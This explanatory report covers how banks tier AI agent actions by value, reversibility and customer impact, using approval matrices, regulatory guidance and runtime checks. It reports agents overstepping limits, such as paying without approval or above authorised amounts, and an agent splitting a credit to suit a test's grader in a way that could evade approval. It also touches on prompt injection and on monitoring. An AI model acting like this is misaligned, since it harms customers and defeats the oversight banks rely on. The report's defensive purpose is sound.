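# Tiering AI agent actions in banks by value, reversibility and customer impact

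## Bank AI agents, delegated authority and approval matrices

An AI agent in a bank is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carries them out through the bank's systems. A chatbot can tell a customer why a fee appeared on a statement, while an agent can also check the fee against the account's terms, refund it and write to the customer. Before a bank turns an agent on, it has to decide which changes the agent may make alone, which need a person's approval and which the agent may never make. The bank sets out these rules in a table called an approval matrix.

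Banks have automated work for decades. A nightly program adds interest to millions of accounts and nobody approves each entry, because programmers fixed the rule beforehand and the same input always gives the same result. An AI agent works out its own steps, often from text that customers and other outsiders write, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks*, an article in the payments trade press, distinguishes automation, which speeds work up, from delegation, which requires the bank to decide what responsibility to give software and on what conditions.

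Only an agent's actions need a decision of this kind. An action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment, freezing an account or sending a letter. Reading a balance is not an action, though it can still breach a customer's privacy. The distinction matters because of how many steps an agent takes. It can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards one goal and go wrong at any of them, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Most of those steps are reading and planning, and only a few affect the customer.

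### From a proposal to a system call

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and fields to fill in. A refund tool might have fields for the account, the amount and the fee entry that the refund cancels. When the model picks a tool, it outputs a short structured request with those fields filled in.

Typically, ordinary software around the model reads the request, checks it and passes it on as a call to an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends instructions to another. The call may go to a payment system, which moves money to other banks; the ledger, which holds the balances; or a customer system, which holds addresses, credit limits and markers such as a freeze. The receiving system sends back a result, which the model uses to plan its next step.

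Nothing happens to the customer until the call is sent, so a bank can place its control between the request and the call. This is much better than placing it in the model's written instructions. A model can misread an instruction not to refund more than $50, and an outsider can try to override that instruction with text planted in an email or a document. The Financial Stability Board lists this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, among the risks. A limit in the surrounding software still applies regardless of what text the model produces, provided the agent has no other route to the ledger.

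The same draft suggests several measures that block other routes or make them visible. Each agent gets its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires, and the bank keeps an audit trail of the agent's transactions. A bank can go further and deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute every payment.

### What banks have running in 2026

The most widely repeated adoption figure, that 52% of financial firms are adopting agentic AI, comes from a survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* repeated the figure in June 2026 alongside news of the Financial Stability Board's draft. Of 352 firms, 29% were piloting agents and 23% had moved beyond pilots to the stages the survey labels scaling or transforming.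 Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions.

The survey covers insurers, asset managers and digital-asset firms as well as banks, and 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees. Firms volunteered and rated themselves, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the adoption figure. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected the answers between October 2025 and January 2026, and adoption has very likely risen since. The larger problem for this report is that a firm whose agent sorts documents counts the same as a firm whose agent pays refunds. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office work, so the share of banks that let an agent move a customer's money is presumably well below half.

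Accounts from individual institutions fit that guess. Leong Yung Chee, chief financial officer of the Singapore bank UOB, told The Business Times in November 2026 that the bank had found about 300 uses for data, analytics and AI, and that 30 of these were bots already working internally as AI agents (*AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*). The agents support staff in identity and money-laundering checks, fraud detection and customer service. Leong did not describe them as making payments or freezing anything on their own. He said that if a bank's AI advice leads to a transaction that goes wrong, the customer will sue the bank, not the software company. A vice-president of Tencent, the Chinese technology group, speaking at the same event as Leong, said that an agentic workflow for complaints in its payments business had cut investigations from more than 20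 days to four.

A case study in the Financial Stability Board draft describes an agent with something closer to real authority. A large, unnamed international bank built the agent to watch for new fraud patterns and propose detection rules to stop them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. According to the draft, it helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier. The case study does not separate the agent's share of that fall from the effect of the bank's other defences. Once live, one rule can block card payments for a great many customers, so each approval can affect far more than one transaction.

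### How banks limit the authority of staff

Banks long ago solved a version of this problem for people through delegated authority, which is the power to commit the bank's money up to a stated limit. The board of directors cannot sign every refund, so it passes part of its power to the chief executive, who passes smaller parts to the heads of each business, and so on down to the branch and the call centre. The board's schedule of delegated authority records the limit for each role. Because the schedule names roles and not individuals, a supervisor gains the limit on taking up the post and loses it on leaving.

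The limits vary with the kind of transaction. A refund reduces the bank's income, while an outgoing payment moves a customer's money out of the bank's control. A write-off gives up a debt, and a higher credit limit exposes the bank to a loss that may come later. The amounts in the schedule below are invented for illustration.

| Transaction | Clerk | Supervisor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee refund | Up to $50 | Up to $250 | Up to $1,000 |
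| Outgoing payment for a customer | Prepares only | Approves up to $10,000 | Approves up to $100,000 |
| Write-off of a debt | None | Up to $500 | Up to $5,000 |
| Increase in a credit limit | None | Up to $2,000 | Up to $10,000 |

Under this schedule, a clerk needs a supervisor's approval to refund a $120 fee, and a $6,000 write-off needs approval from someone above the manager.

A limit caps how much a role may commit, but by itself it would not stop a supervisor from sending $9,000 to a friend. Banks therefore use maker-checker, the rule that one person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it, so that nobody can complete a risky transaction alone, however senior they are. The payment software enforces the rule by refusing an approval from the login that created the payment. In the schedule above, an outgoing payment of $40 needs a checker, but a clerk's $40 refund does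 not.

Both ideas reappear in the guidance on agents. The Financial Stability Board draft lists human approval or dual authorisation (sign-off by two people) for agents' transactions "above a certain value", and lets each bank set that value. Banks can choose among the listed practices, none of which is binding. The draft also suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version of 15 October 2026 dropped that line, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported, and instead stated that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank can therefore start from its staff schedule, but whether an agent should simply inherit the limits of the clerk it replaces is disputed.

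### The approval matrix

The approval matrix assigns each kind of action to an action tier, which is the level of approval it needs before the agent's software carries it out. There are usually four tiers.

In the lowest tier, the software carries out the agent's action at once and logs it. In the second, it also notifies a named member of staff. This tier is only useful where that person can still undo the action after reading the message, which rules out many payments. In the third, the software holds the action until a person approves or refuses it, a step known as escalation. In the last tier, the action is forbidden. The software rejects it, and staff cannot override this by approving it. If the work needs doing, a member of staff does it from the beginning under their own login.

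The Financial Stability Board draft calls similar arrangements "human-in-the-loop", where a person approves every decision, and "human-on-the-loop", where a person steps in periodically or when something looks wrong. It matches these arrangements to use cases, whereas an approval matrix sets the approval needed for each action. The same customer service agent may refund small fees alone but need a supervisor's approval to change a credit limit. Action tiers likewise apply to individual actions, unlike materiality tiers, which are the risk ratings a bank gives to whole models or AI use cases.

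People cannot keep up if every action has to wait for approval, although that rule would be simpler. The draft calls real-time human monitoring of agents impractical as their use grows, and it advises firms to investigate when staff repeatedly approve an agent's proposals without changes. A supervisor with 600 refunds in the queue is unlikely to read the one that matters. The matrix therefore has to reserve human review for some actions and let others through unseen. This is consistent with the final guidance, which, according to CNA, says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

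For safety, any action the approval matrix doesn't list should be forbidden by default. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes final guidance saying that agents' capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". Without this default, a developer who added a tool for closing accounts would let the agent close them before anyone had assigned that action a tier.

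A table of tiers is also an incomplete control. Deloitte's *AI Operating Models in Banking* recommends that a bank define in advance what the agent can decide without a person, what triggers escalation, who owns the escalation path and which outcomes call for an immediate halt. The matrix covers the first two, so the bank has to name the people and build a way to halt the agent separately. The bank's three lines of defence (the business, the functions that challenge it and internal audit) share the job of setting and checking the tiers.

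### One fee refund, step by step

Suppose a bank has charged a customer a $35 late fee twice, and the customer complains in the bank's app. The bank's approval matrix lets the AI agent refund fees of up to $50 on its own.

The agent first reads the account history and the fee terms. No tier applies to these steps because they don't change anything. The agent finds two identical fees on the same day and proposes a refund by submitting a request with the account number, the amount, a reason code and a reference to the second fee.

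The surrounding software now checks the request against the bank's records rather than the agent's description of them. It confirms that the fee exists, that the amount matches and that nobody has already refunded it. Then it looks up the tier. A $35 fee refund to the customer's own account is below the $50 threshold, so the software sends the call to the ledger under the agent's own identifier. The ledger takes $35 from the bank's fee income and adds it to the customer's balance. The call carries a unique reference so that the ledger does not pay twice if the connection drops and the software resends it. The message telling the customer about the refund is a separate action with its own row in the matrix.

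For a $120 fee, the software would hold the call and put the proposal in a supervisor's queue with the two fee entries. If the supervisor approves, the software should send exactly the call the supervisor saw, because if the model writes the request again, the ledger could receive something the supervisor didn't approve.

In a third version, the amount is still $35, but the customer asks for the money to go to an account at another bank. The ledger would then show an outgoing payment rather than a fee refund, and the bank may struggle to recover the money if the person using the app is a thief. A sensible matrix would hold or forbid this call, even though the amount is the same.

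A bank that builds an approval matrix scores each kind of action on three measures, because the amount alone cannot determine the tier. The money at stake is the amount the action moves or commits. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost the bank can restore the state before the action. Customer impact is the harm a wrong action does to the customer, financial or otherwise, given that customer's situation. A mistaken freeze on an account moves no money and a clerk can lift it, but if it happens on the morning rent is due, the customer may be in serious trouble before anyone lifts it.

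## Rating the system and rating each action

Banks rate an AI agent as a whole and also rate each action it proposes. Following their older practice of rating whole models, they give the agent a materiality tier before launch, which determines how much testing, documentation and monitoring it receives. While the agent runs, the surrounding software looks up an action tier for each proposal based on the money at stake, reversibility and customer impact. A $35 refund and a $120 refund by the same agent can therefore have different action tiers.

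### Materiality tiers

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which contain some of the newest rules on rating AI systems. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, lists AI agents among those forms.

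In its November 2025 draft guidelines, MAS asked institutions to assess materiality by impact, complexity and reliance (announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025). Roughly, impact is the damage if the AI performs badly, complexity is how hard the technology is to understand and test, and reliance is how far the bank acts on the AI's output without a person checking it.

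A servicing agent, which handles routine requests from retail customers, rates high on impact because it can reach every customer's account, and high on complexity because a language model chooses the steps. Its reliance rating depends on how the bank sets it up. Reliance is moderate if staff carry out every change, and high if the agent refunds fees alone at night. A tool that uses the same language model to tidy up internal emails would rate low on impact and probably on reliance.

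Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* explains that the draft also separated inherent materiality, the risk before any controls, from residual materiality, the risk left after them. The bank records the rating in an inventory of its AI systems, along with details such as each system's purpose, data and validation status.

The final text keeps this approach, though press accounts describe the factors slightly differently. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* mentions "factors such as" the potential consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the institution grants the system. These match impact and reliance fairly well, and complexity presumably still counts. MAS accepts basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, where poor performance is unlikely to do material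 harm. It expects stricter scrutiny and controls for AI that makes credit decisions or otherwise has a major effect on customers.

Institutions have to meet the Guidelines in two phases, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Sections 3 and 4, on board oversight and on the inventory and risk assessment, apply from 7 October 2027. Sections 5 and 6, which include testing, monitoring and human oversight, apply by 7 October 2028. A bank that only just met the deadlines could therefore rate an agent as high risk and then run it for a year without all the controls that go with that rating. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents, so Singapore's position on them is not final.

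British and American supervisors started with models that produce numbers, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in 2023. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA asks these banks to put each model in a tier by materiality and complexity, and to validate models in the higher tiers more thoroughly. Materiality includes the size of the exposures a model affects and how much business decisions rely on it. When assessing complexity, a bank can also consider how explainable the model is. The statement's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can plausibly cover a language model that proposes account changes.

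The best-known American text, SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, fits agents less well. It also recommends more rigorous testing of more important models, but it defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a decision to close an account is not an estimate. The US agencies appear to have replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, an American bank has to decide for itself how to rate an agent, although it still has a general duty to manage the risk.

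### Where one tier per agent fails

Suppose the servicing agent handles 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 9,000 are for information such as a balance, 960 are for small refunds and 40 are for account closures. A mistaken closure can stop someone's salary from arriving and their bills from being paid.

If the bank rates the agent as high risk and makes staff approve every action, they have to review 10,000 items to find the 40 that need care. If it rates the agent by its typical request, nobody reviews the closures. A rating in between is too strict for the balance questions and too loose for the closures.

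A bank could split the agent in two, with one agent that only reads and another that closes accounts, and rate them separately. This is good practice anyway, since an agent without a closure tool cannot close accounts. But splitting only works where the risk depends on the type of action. A payment tool can send $20 to the customer's own savings account or $20,000 to an account the customer has never paid before, and no bank will build a separate agent for each combination of amount and destination. The bank also sets the materiality tier before launch, when it doesn't yet have these details, so only a check on each proposed action can take them into account.

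### What action tiers miss

Action tiers have the opposite weakness. They take the quality of the agent for granted.

Suppose a bank lets its agent refund fees of up to $50 on its own, and the agent makes 20,000 refunds a month, averaging $30. The software confirms that each fee exists and hasn't already been refunded, but it can't tell whether the bank was right to charge it. The expected monthly loss is the number of refunds, times the share that are wrong, times the average amount. If 1% are wrong, the bank loses $6,000 a month. If the bank tested the model badly and 8% are wrong, it loses $48,000 a month, even though every refund is within the $50 limit.

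The action tier limits the amount in this calculation but does not affect the error rate. Testing before launch has to address the error rate, and the materiality tier determines how much testing there is. Errors by one agent also tend to resemble each other, unlike the scattered mistakes of a tired clerk. An agent that misreads a clause in the fee terms will probably misread it for every customer with that type of account.

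Steps that look harmless individually can also cause harm together. An agent might change the phone number on an account, send a new login code to that number, add a payee and then pay the payee $40. A matrix that scores each step separately could let all four through. Thieves use this sequence to take over accounts, and the $40 may be a trial before a larger payment.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) draft suggested that monitoring an agent's steps may need help from another AI agent, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A second agent could spot patterns that nobody had written a rule for, but it could also miss the same things as the first, particularly if both run on the same language model. For known patterns like the one above, an ordinary rule is cheaper and easier to test. The rule could hold any payment to a new payee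 within some days of a change of phone number, but it would need a record of what the agent has already done on the account.

### SAFR's check before each action

The most detailed public design for rating actions as they happen is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that MAS published with financial institutions and technology firms on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is aimed at agents that act rather than recommend, such as by initiating payments or approving credit applications. SAFR places a checkpoint between the agent's decision and the system that would carry it out. *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes four components that exchange a single structured record called the governance envelope. This record contains the agent's intended action,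 the reasons for it and the supporting evidence.

In the case of the customer charged twice, the envelope would contain a $35 refund, the reason "duplicate fee" and references to the two ledger entries. The agent identity component checks that the proposal comes from an agent in the bank's register and matches that agent's entry. Nothing else happens until this check succeeds. In its response to the FSB draft, JPMorgan Chase similarly called for firms to be able to tell an agent's actions apart from those of people and traditional software. If the agent used a clerk's login, the bank could not check its proposals against the register or tell its actions apart from the clerk's.

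The controls repository holds the bank's rules in a form that software can apply. These rules come from the bank's own policies, regulation, the terms of each product and mandates that users have given. For the refund, they would include the $50 threshold and the requirement that the fee be real and not yet refunded. The repository would also hold an approval matrix.

The disposition engine then compares the proposal with the rules and returns one of four outcomes:

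- Auto-execute sends the call to the ledger.
- Observe also lets the action proceed, but flags it for monitoring.
- Escalate sends the proposal to a person for review.
- Deny rejects it.

These outcomes are close to the four action tiers of an approval matrix (log, notify, hold and forbid). But the matrix assigns a tier to each kind of action, while the disposition engine evaluates each proposal using all its details. For example, it could approve the $35 refund from a registered agent and deny an identical refund from an unregistered one.

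Finally, the audit log records the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome. It is append-only, so nobody can edit or delete an earlier entry, and any tampering leaves a trace. Investigators can use it after something goes wrong. A bank could also let the disposition engine read the log to get the history that the phone number rule requires.

Fintech News Singapore reported that a bank can install SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the agent itself produces the governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts an existing agent's calls. The gateway suits agents that the bank bought from a supplier and cannot rebuild, but it may not capture the reason for a call. Native integration supplies the reason, but the bank must rely on the agent to declare what it is about to do, so the ledger and payment systems should refuse any call that arrives without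 a record. In both designs, the rules should test the evidence and give the stated reason little weight.

Fintech News Singapore lists case studies from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC and Bank of Singapore. Rajah & Tann Asia sorts the applications into three groups: payments and treasury operations, where agents carry out routine transactions within preset mandates; wealth management, where they review documents and write structured assessments; and client engagement, where they produce insights and draft material for staff. Only the first group clearly involves agents moving money, since a draft doesn't affect the customer until somebody sends it. Neither summary reports how many actions the checkpoint escalated or how many wrong ones it stopped, so the cases are reasonable evidence that firms can fit such a checkpoint into real workflows but weak evidence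 that it catches errors.

SAFR is not supervisory guidance, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. MAS made no commitment when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory, according to a Fintech News Singapore article published shortly before the final Guidelines. A bank in Singapore can therefore ignore SAFR but not the Guidelines.

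In Singapore, control at the moment of action comes on top of model oversight. Three months after SAFR, MAS issued Guidelines under which institutions still have to rate their AI systems. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* therefore overstates the change when it presents SAFR as a shift away from static oversight of models.

### The FSB's triggers for human approval

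The FSB's final report of 15 October 2026 connects the two ratings more directly. It says that how closely people oversee an AI system should depend on the materiality and risk of the use and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek technology press report. The June draft had the same five factors. The final version adds the triggers for human approval and the statement that more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reported. The FSB warns, in a passage that PYMNTS quotes to explain its reasons, that highly autonomous agents "may act unpredictably or outside intended boundaries" and so carry out unauthorised or erroneous actions.

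This changes the emphasis of the draft, which The Asian Banker reported had pointed to "human-in-command" for agents. Under that arrangement, people oversee the limits of an agent's autonomy but do not approve individual decisions. Triggers are a compromise between that arrangement and approval of every decision. People set the limits in advance, and the software sends them only the proposals that meet a stated condition.

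The FSB leaves the conditions to each firm. In an approval matrix, a trigger is any fact that moves a proposal into the tier where the software holds it for a person to approve. Software can test for triggers such as an amount above the threshold, a payee the customer has never paid, or a mismatch between the agent's evidence and the ledger. "When the agent is unsure" is a much weaker trigger because it depends on the model detecting its own mistake. An agent that has misread the fee terms will usually propose the refund without reporting any uncertainty.

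### Combining the two ratings

A bank has to write its own rule for combining the ratings. A simple one is to let the materiality tier set a minimum action tier, or floor. The software looks up the action in the matrix, looks up the floor for the agent, and applies whichever is stricter:

action tier applied = the stricter of (tier in the matrix, floor for the agent)

The table applies this rule to an agent with a high materiality tier, before and after it has passed independent testing. The tiers are invented for illustration.

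| Proposed action | Tier in the matrix | Testing passed (floor: notify) | Testing not finished (floor: hold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 fee refund | Log | Notify | Hold |
| Card freeze at the customer's request | Notify | Notify | Hold |
| Closure of an account | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| $20,000 payment to a new payee | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

An agent with a low materiality tier would have a floor of "log", which changes nothing, so the matrix alone would decide.

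A high floor can bring back the problem of one rating per agent. With a floor of "hold", staff would have to approve all 960 small refunds a day. The bank should keep this floor only for a short period and with few customers. It can also use staff decisions from that period to measure how often the agent is wrong. After that, a floor of "notify" takes much less staff time, and staff can check a sample of the refunds.

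The floor can only make a tier stricter, so an excellent test record does not loosen the tier for closing accounts. Testing lowers the chance that the agent closes an account by mistake, but it does not reduce the harm to the customer when that happens. If the bank has enough evidence to trust agents with closures, it is better to change that row of the matrix openly than to let a good score for the whole agent override it.

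The bank should also base the floor on the inherent rating, adjusted for test results, and not on the residual rating, which already reflects controls, including the approval matrix. If a bank lowered an agent's residual rating because staff approve its closures, and then used the lower rating to drop the approval, it would remove the control that justified the lower rating.

The actions an agent can take should also affect its materiality tier. An agent that can close accounts should not have a low tier, even if it rarely closes one. When a developer gives an agent a new tool, the bank has to rate the agent again, because the earlier tests did not cover the new tool or the ways the agent might combine it with the old ones.

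## Money thresholds and what they measure

The $50 refund limit in the earlier examples is a money threshold, which uses the payment amount as a proxy for the possible loss. Banks like these thresholds because every payment instruction includes an amount, so software can check it immediately and nobody has to make a judgement. But the amount can be far larger or smaller than what the bank could lose.

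### Face value, exposure and loss

Face value is the amount written on the transaction. Exposure is the most the bank could lose if the action is wrong. Loss is the money permanently gone after the bank has corrected what it can, so it depends partly on the share that can be recovered.

If an agent mistakenly moves £80,000 from a customer's current account to her savings account at the same bank, the money is still in her name and the bank can move it back. The bank might have to cover only some interest and the cost of a bounced bill. A threshold based on face value would still send the transfer to a senior manager.

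For a credit limit change, the amount can instead understate the bank's exposure. Suppose the bank has suspended a customer's unused £20,000 credit line, and its system reactivates a line whenever somebody saves a new limit. An agent that raises the limit by £500 moves no money, but the customer can now borrow £20,500. The matrix should therefore specify which amount each threshold applies to. For payments, this could be the money leaving the customer's accounts at the bank, and for credit, the total increase in what the customer can borrow.

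A trading error at Citigroup shows how far apart these amounts can be. In May 2022, a trader in its London-based trading arm meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, reported that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the remaining $189 billion to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The bank's loss would have been less than $1.4 billion, because it received the proceeds of those sales.

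AI agents also make errors that affect only part of the amount. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four language models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per model at each task. One task was to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the agent paid out exactly $40,000 but in the wrong shares, giving one partner $165 too much. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 paid two suppliers $32,800 instead of the authorised $11,480 in five of its eight attempts. A threshold would catch the second error only if the software applied the threshold to the amount in the agent's call rather than the authorised amount.

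### The break-even threshold

A review is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss on average, that is, if pdV > c. Here p is the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, d is the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, V is the amount lost if a wrong one goes through, and c is the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per action is p × V. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses get through, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × V, but the bank also pays c. Review is therefore cheaper when

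p × d × V > c

and the break-even threshold is

V* = c / (p × d)

Suppose a review takes eight minutes and the reviewer costs £30 an hour, so each review costs £4. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, the break-even payment value is V* = 4 / (0.001 × 0.8) = £5,000. Reviewing 10,000 payments of £5,000 each costs £40,000 and stops eight of the ten wrong payments, which saves £40,000. If the payments were £500 each, the same reviews would save only £4,000.

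The threshold moves a great deal with p and d. All the rows below keep the cost of a review at £4.

| Error rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Break-even threshold (V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8 | £50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | £5,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | £13,333 |
| 1% | 0.8 | £500 |
| 1% | 0.3 | £1,333 |
| 10% | 0.8 | £50 |

Awkwardly, the formula justifies fewer reviews when reviewers are worse. If d is 0.3, letting a £10,000 payment through unseen is cheaper on average, because a review costs £4 and prevents only £3 of expected loss. But the expected loss without review is still £10 per payment. A bank in this position should improve the review or stop the agent from making payments of that size, rather than treat £13,333 as a safe limit.

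Reviewers also stop good payments. If they wrongly refuse a share f of the good ones, and each refusal costs w in complaints, compensation and repeated work, the threshold becomes

V* = (c + (1 − p) × f × w) / (p × d)

If f is 2% and a wrong refusal costs £50 (w), the threshold in the base example rises from £5,000 to about £6,250. If w is £500, the threshold rises to about £17,500. Delay affects every payment in the queue, including those the reviewer approves, so its cost belongs in c.

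### How often agents get bank tasks wrong

The best-known tests of service agents are the tau-bench family, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and software checks the final state of a database. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking version with 97 tasks, such as disputing a transaction or replacing a card. The agent has to find the rules in about 700 documents and make nine or ten tool calls per task on average. When the paper came out in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks. Even with the right documents supplied, the best score was 39.7%.

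By December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3%, and two other models were within a point of it. The results may not include some of the newest models, because Artificial Analysis replaced this test in its main index in September.

With a 49% failure rate, the formula gives a threshold of about £10, so a person would have to review nearly every payment. But a failed task is often not a wrong payment. For example, agents failed by recommending the second-best savings account or by requesting a credit limit increase while a dispute was still open. An error closer to a wrong payment was crediting money without checking when customers falsely claimed that the bank had approved their disputes. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures to trusting customers' claims in this way. If that share still held, these errors would occur in about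 2% of all tasks, and the threshold would be £250.

Bank-World tests actions closer to those in an approval matrix. The four models fully completed between 34% and 55% of attempts at tasks given in a single instruction, and between 36.5% and 44% where a simulated employee supplied information along the way. Rupawalla also examined nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before paying. In 41 (16%) of the 255 attempts that reached a payment, the agent paid without approval or paid an amount other than the one approved. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon read that its request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, though it had authority for only $43,650.

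That 16% is a strong reason to enforce approvals in software outside the model, but it is a poor estimate of p. In 31 of the 41 cases, the agent paid without approval, and software that held the call for approval would have stopped all 31. Such software would not necessarily stop errors in the proposal itself. In a task about returned goods, for example, agents charged the customer the same fees twice in 27 of 32 attempts, usually leaving the customer $344.20 short. Both charges could look legitimate to a reviewer who saw them separately.

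Rupawalla cautions that the results describe these 50 tasks, not banking work in general. Refunding a duplicate fee is much easier than most of the tasks, so a bank's own error rate on refunds could be far lower. But the tests don't support assuming a rate of 0.1%, and a bank that wants to use that figure would need to measure its own error rate first.

Measuring such a low rate takes many cases. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint on the time that AI saves, applies the standard statistical rule that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q takes about 3/q audited cases with no errors. For 0.1%, that is about 3,000 cases. The servicing agent that makes 960 small refunds a day would reach that number in just over three days, but a type of payment it makes 40 times a day would take 75 days. The audits also have to be more careful than ordinary reviews, because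 every error the auditor misses lowers the measured error rate.

A bank cannot work out how much review it needs from p alone, even if p is accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's likely errors were easier to identify in advance.

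### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate in the base example is probably generous. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, also assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. The simulation tests rates of 60% and 100% as well, but none of these rates was measured from actual reviewers. It also assumes that one flag in five is false and still takes up a reviewer's time.

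*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports less encouraging results from three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A bank that judged its approval screen by speed or by how staff felt about it could easily believe that d had risen when it hadn't.

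Trials of scientific peer review have measured catch rates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine on average. A catch rate of 0.3 would raise the base threshold to £13,333. Checking a payment against an invoice is much easier than finding a flaw in a manuscript, so bank staff may do considerably better. They may also do much worse if the screen lets them approve without reading. The mistaken Citigroup order set off 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override most of them without reading them all.

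The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves, because reviewers who rarely see an error stop looking. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. Human reviewers may react less sharply. If p fell from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold would rise from £500 to £5,000 if d stayed at 0.8, but to £10,000 if d fell to 0.4 as a result.

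A bank can measure d by planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many staff catch under their normal workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this test. If staff catch 62 of 100 planted errors, d is 0.62 and the base threshold is about £6,450. The software must block the planted payments even if someone approves them.

### What a review costs

Human review is probably the largest running cost of many bank agents. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable cost of a bank's AI customer service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for.

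The formula needs a cost per review, though, not a share of total cost. Other figures in the same article allow a rough estimate. An agent that onboards 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and one that onboards 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so each extra customer adds about $2. If 70% to 75% of that pays for oversight, and experts review 10% to 20% of cases, as McKinsey expects for new customers, one review costs about $7 to $15. This estimate combines a consultancy's figures for two kinds of work, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude. At £10 a review, the base threshold would be £12,500.

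The formula also leaves out reasons for review other than money. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times), Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that no single formula can show whether a checkpoint works. A bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer seldom changes anything.

### Split payments and running totals

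A break-even threshold applies to one action at a time. With a £5,000 limit, an agent could make 200 payments of £4,900 in an afternoon, totalling £980,000, without any approval. A thief who knows or guesses the limit can ask for several payments just below it.

An agent may also split a payment without being asked. In a development run of Bank-World, Gemini considered posting one credit of $204 but posted $121 and $83 instead, because it assumed the test's grading software would check for two deposits. The customer received the right amount, but if credits over $150 had required approval, the split would have avoided it.

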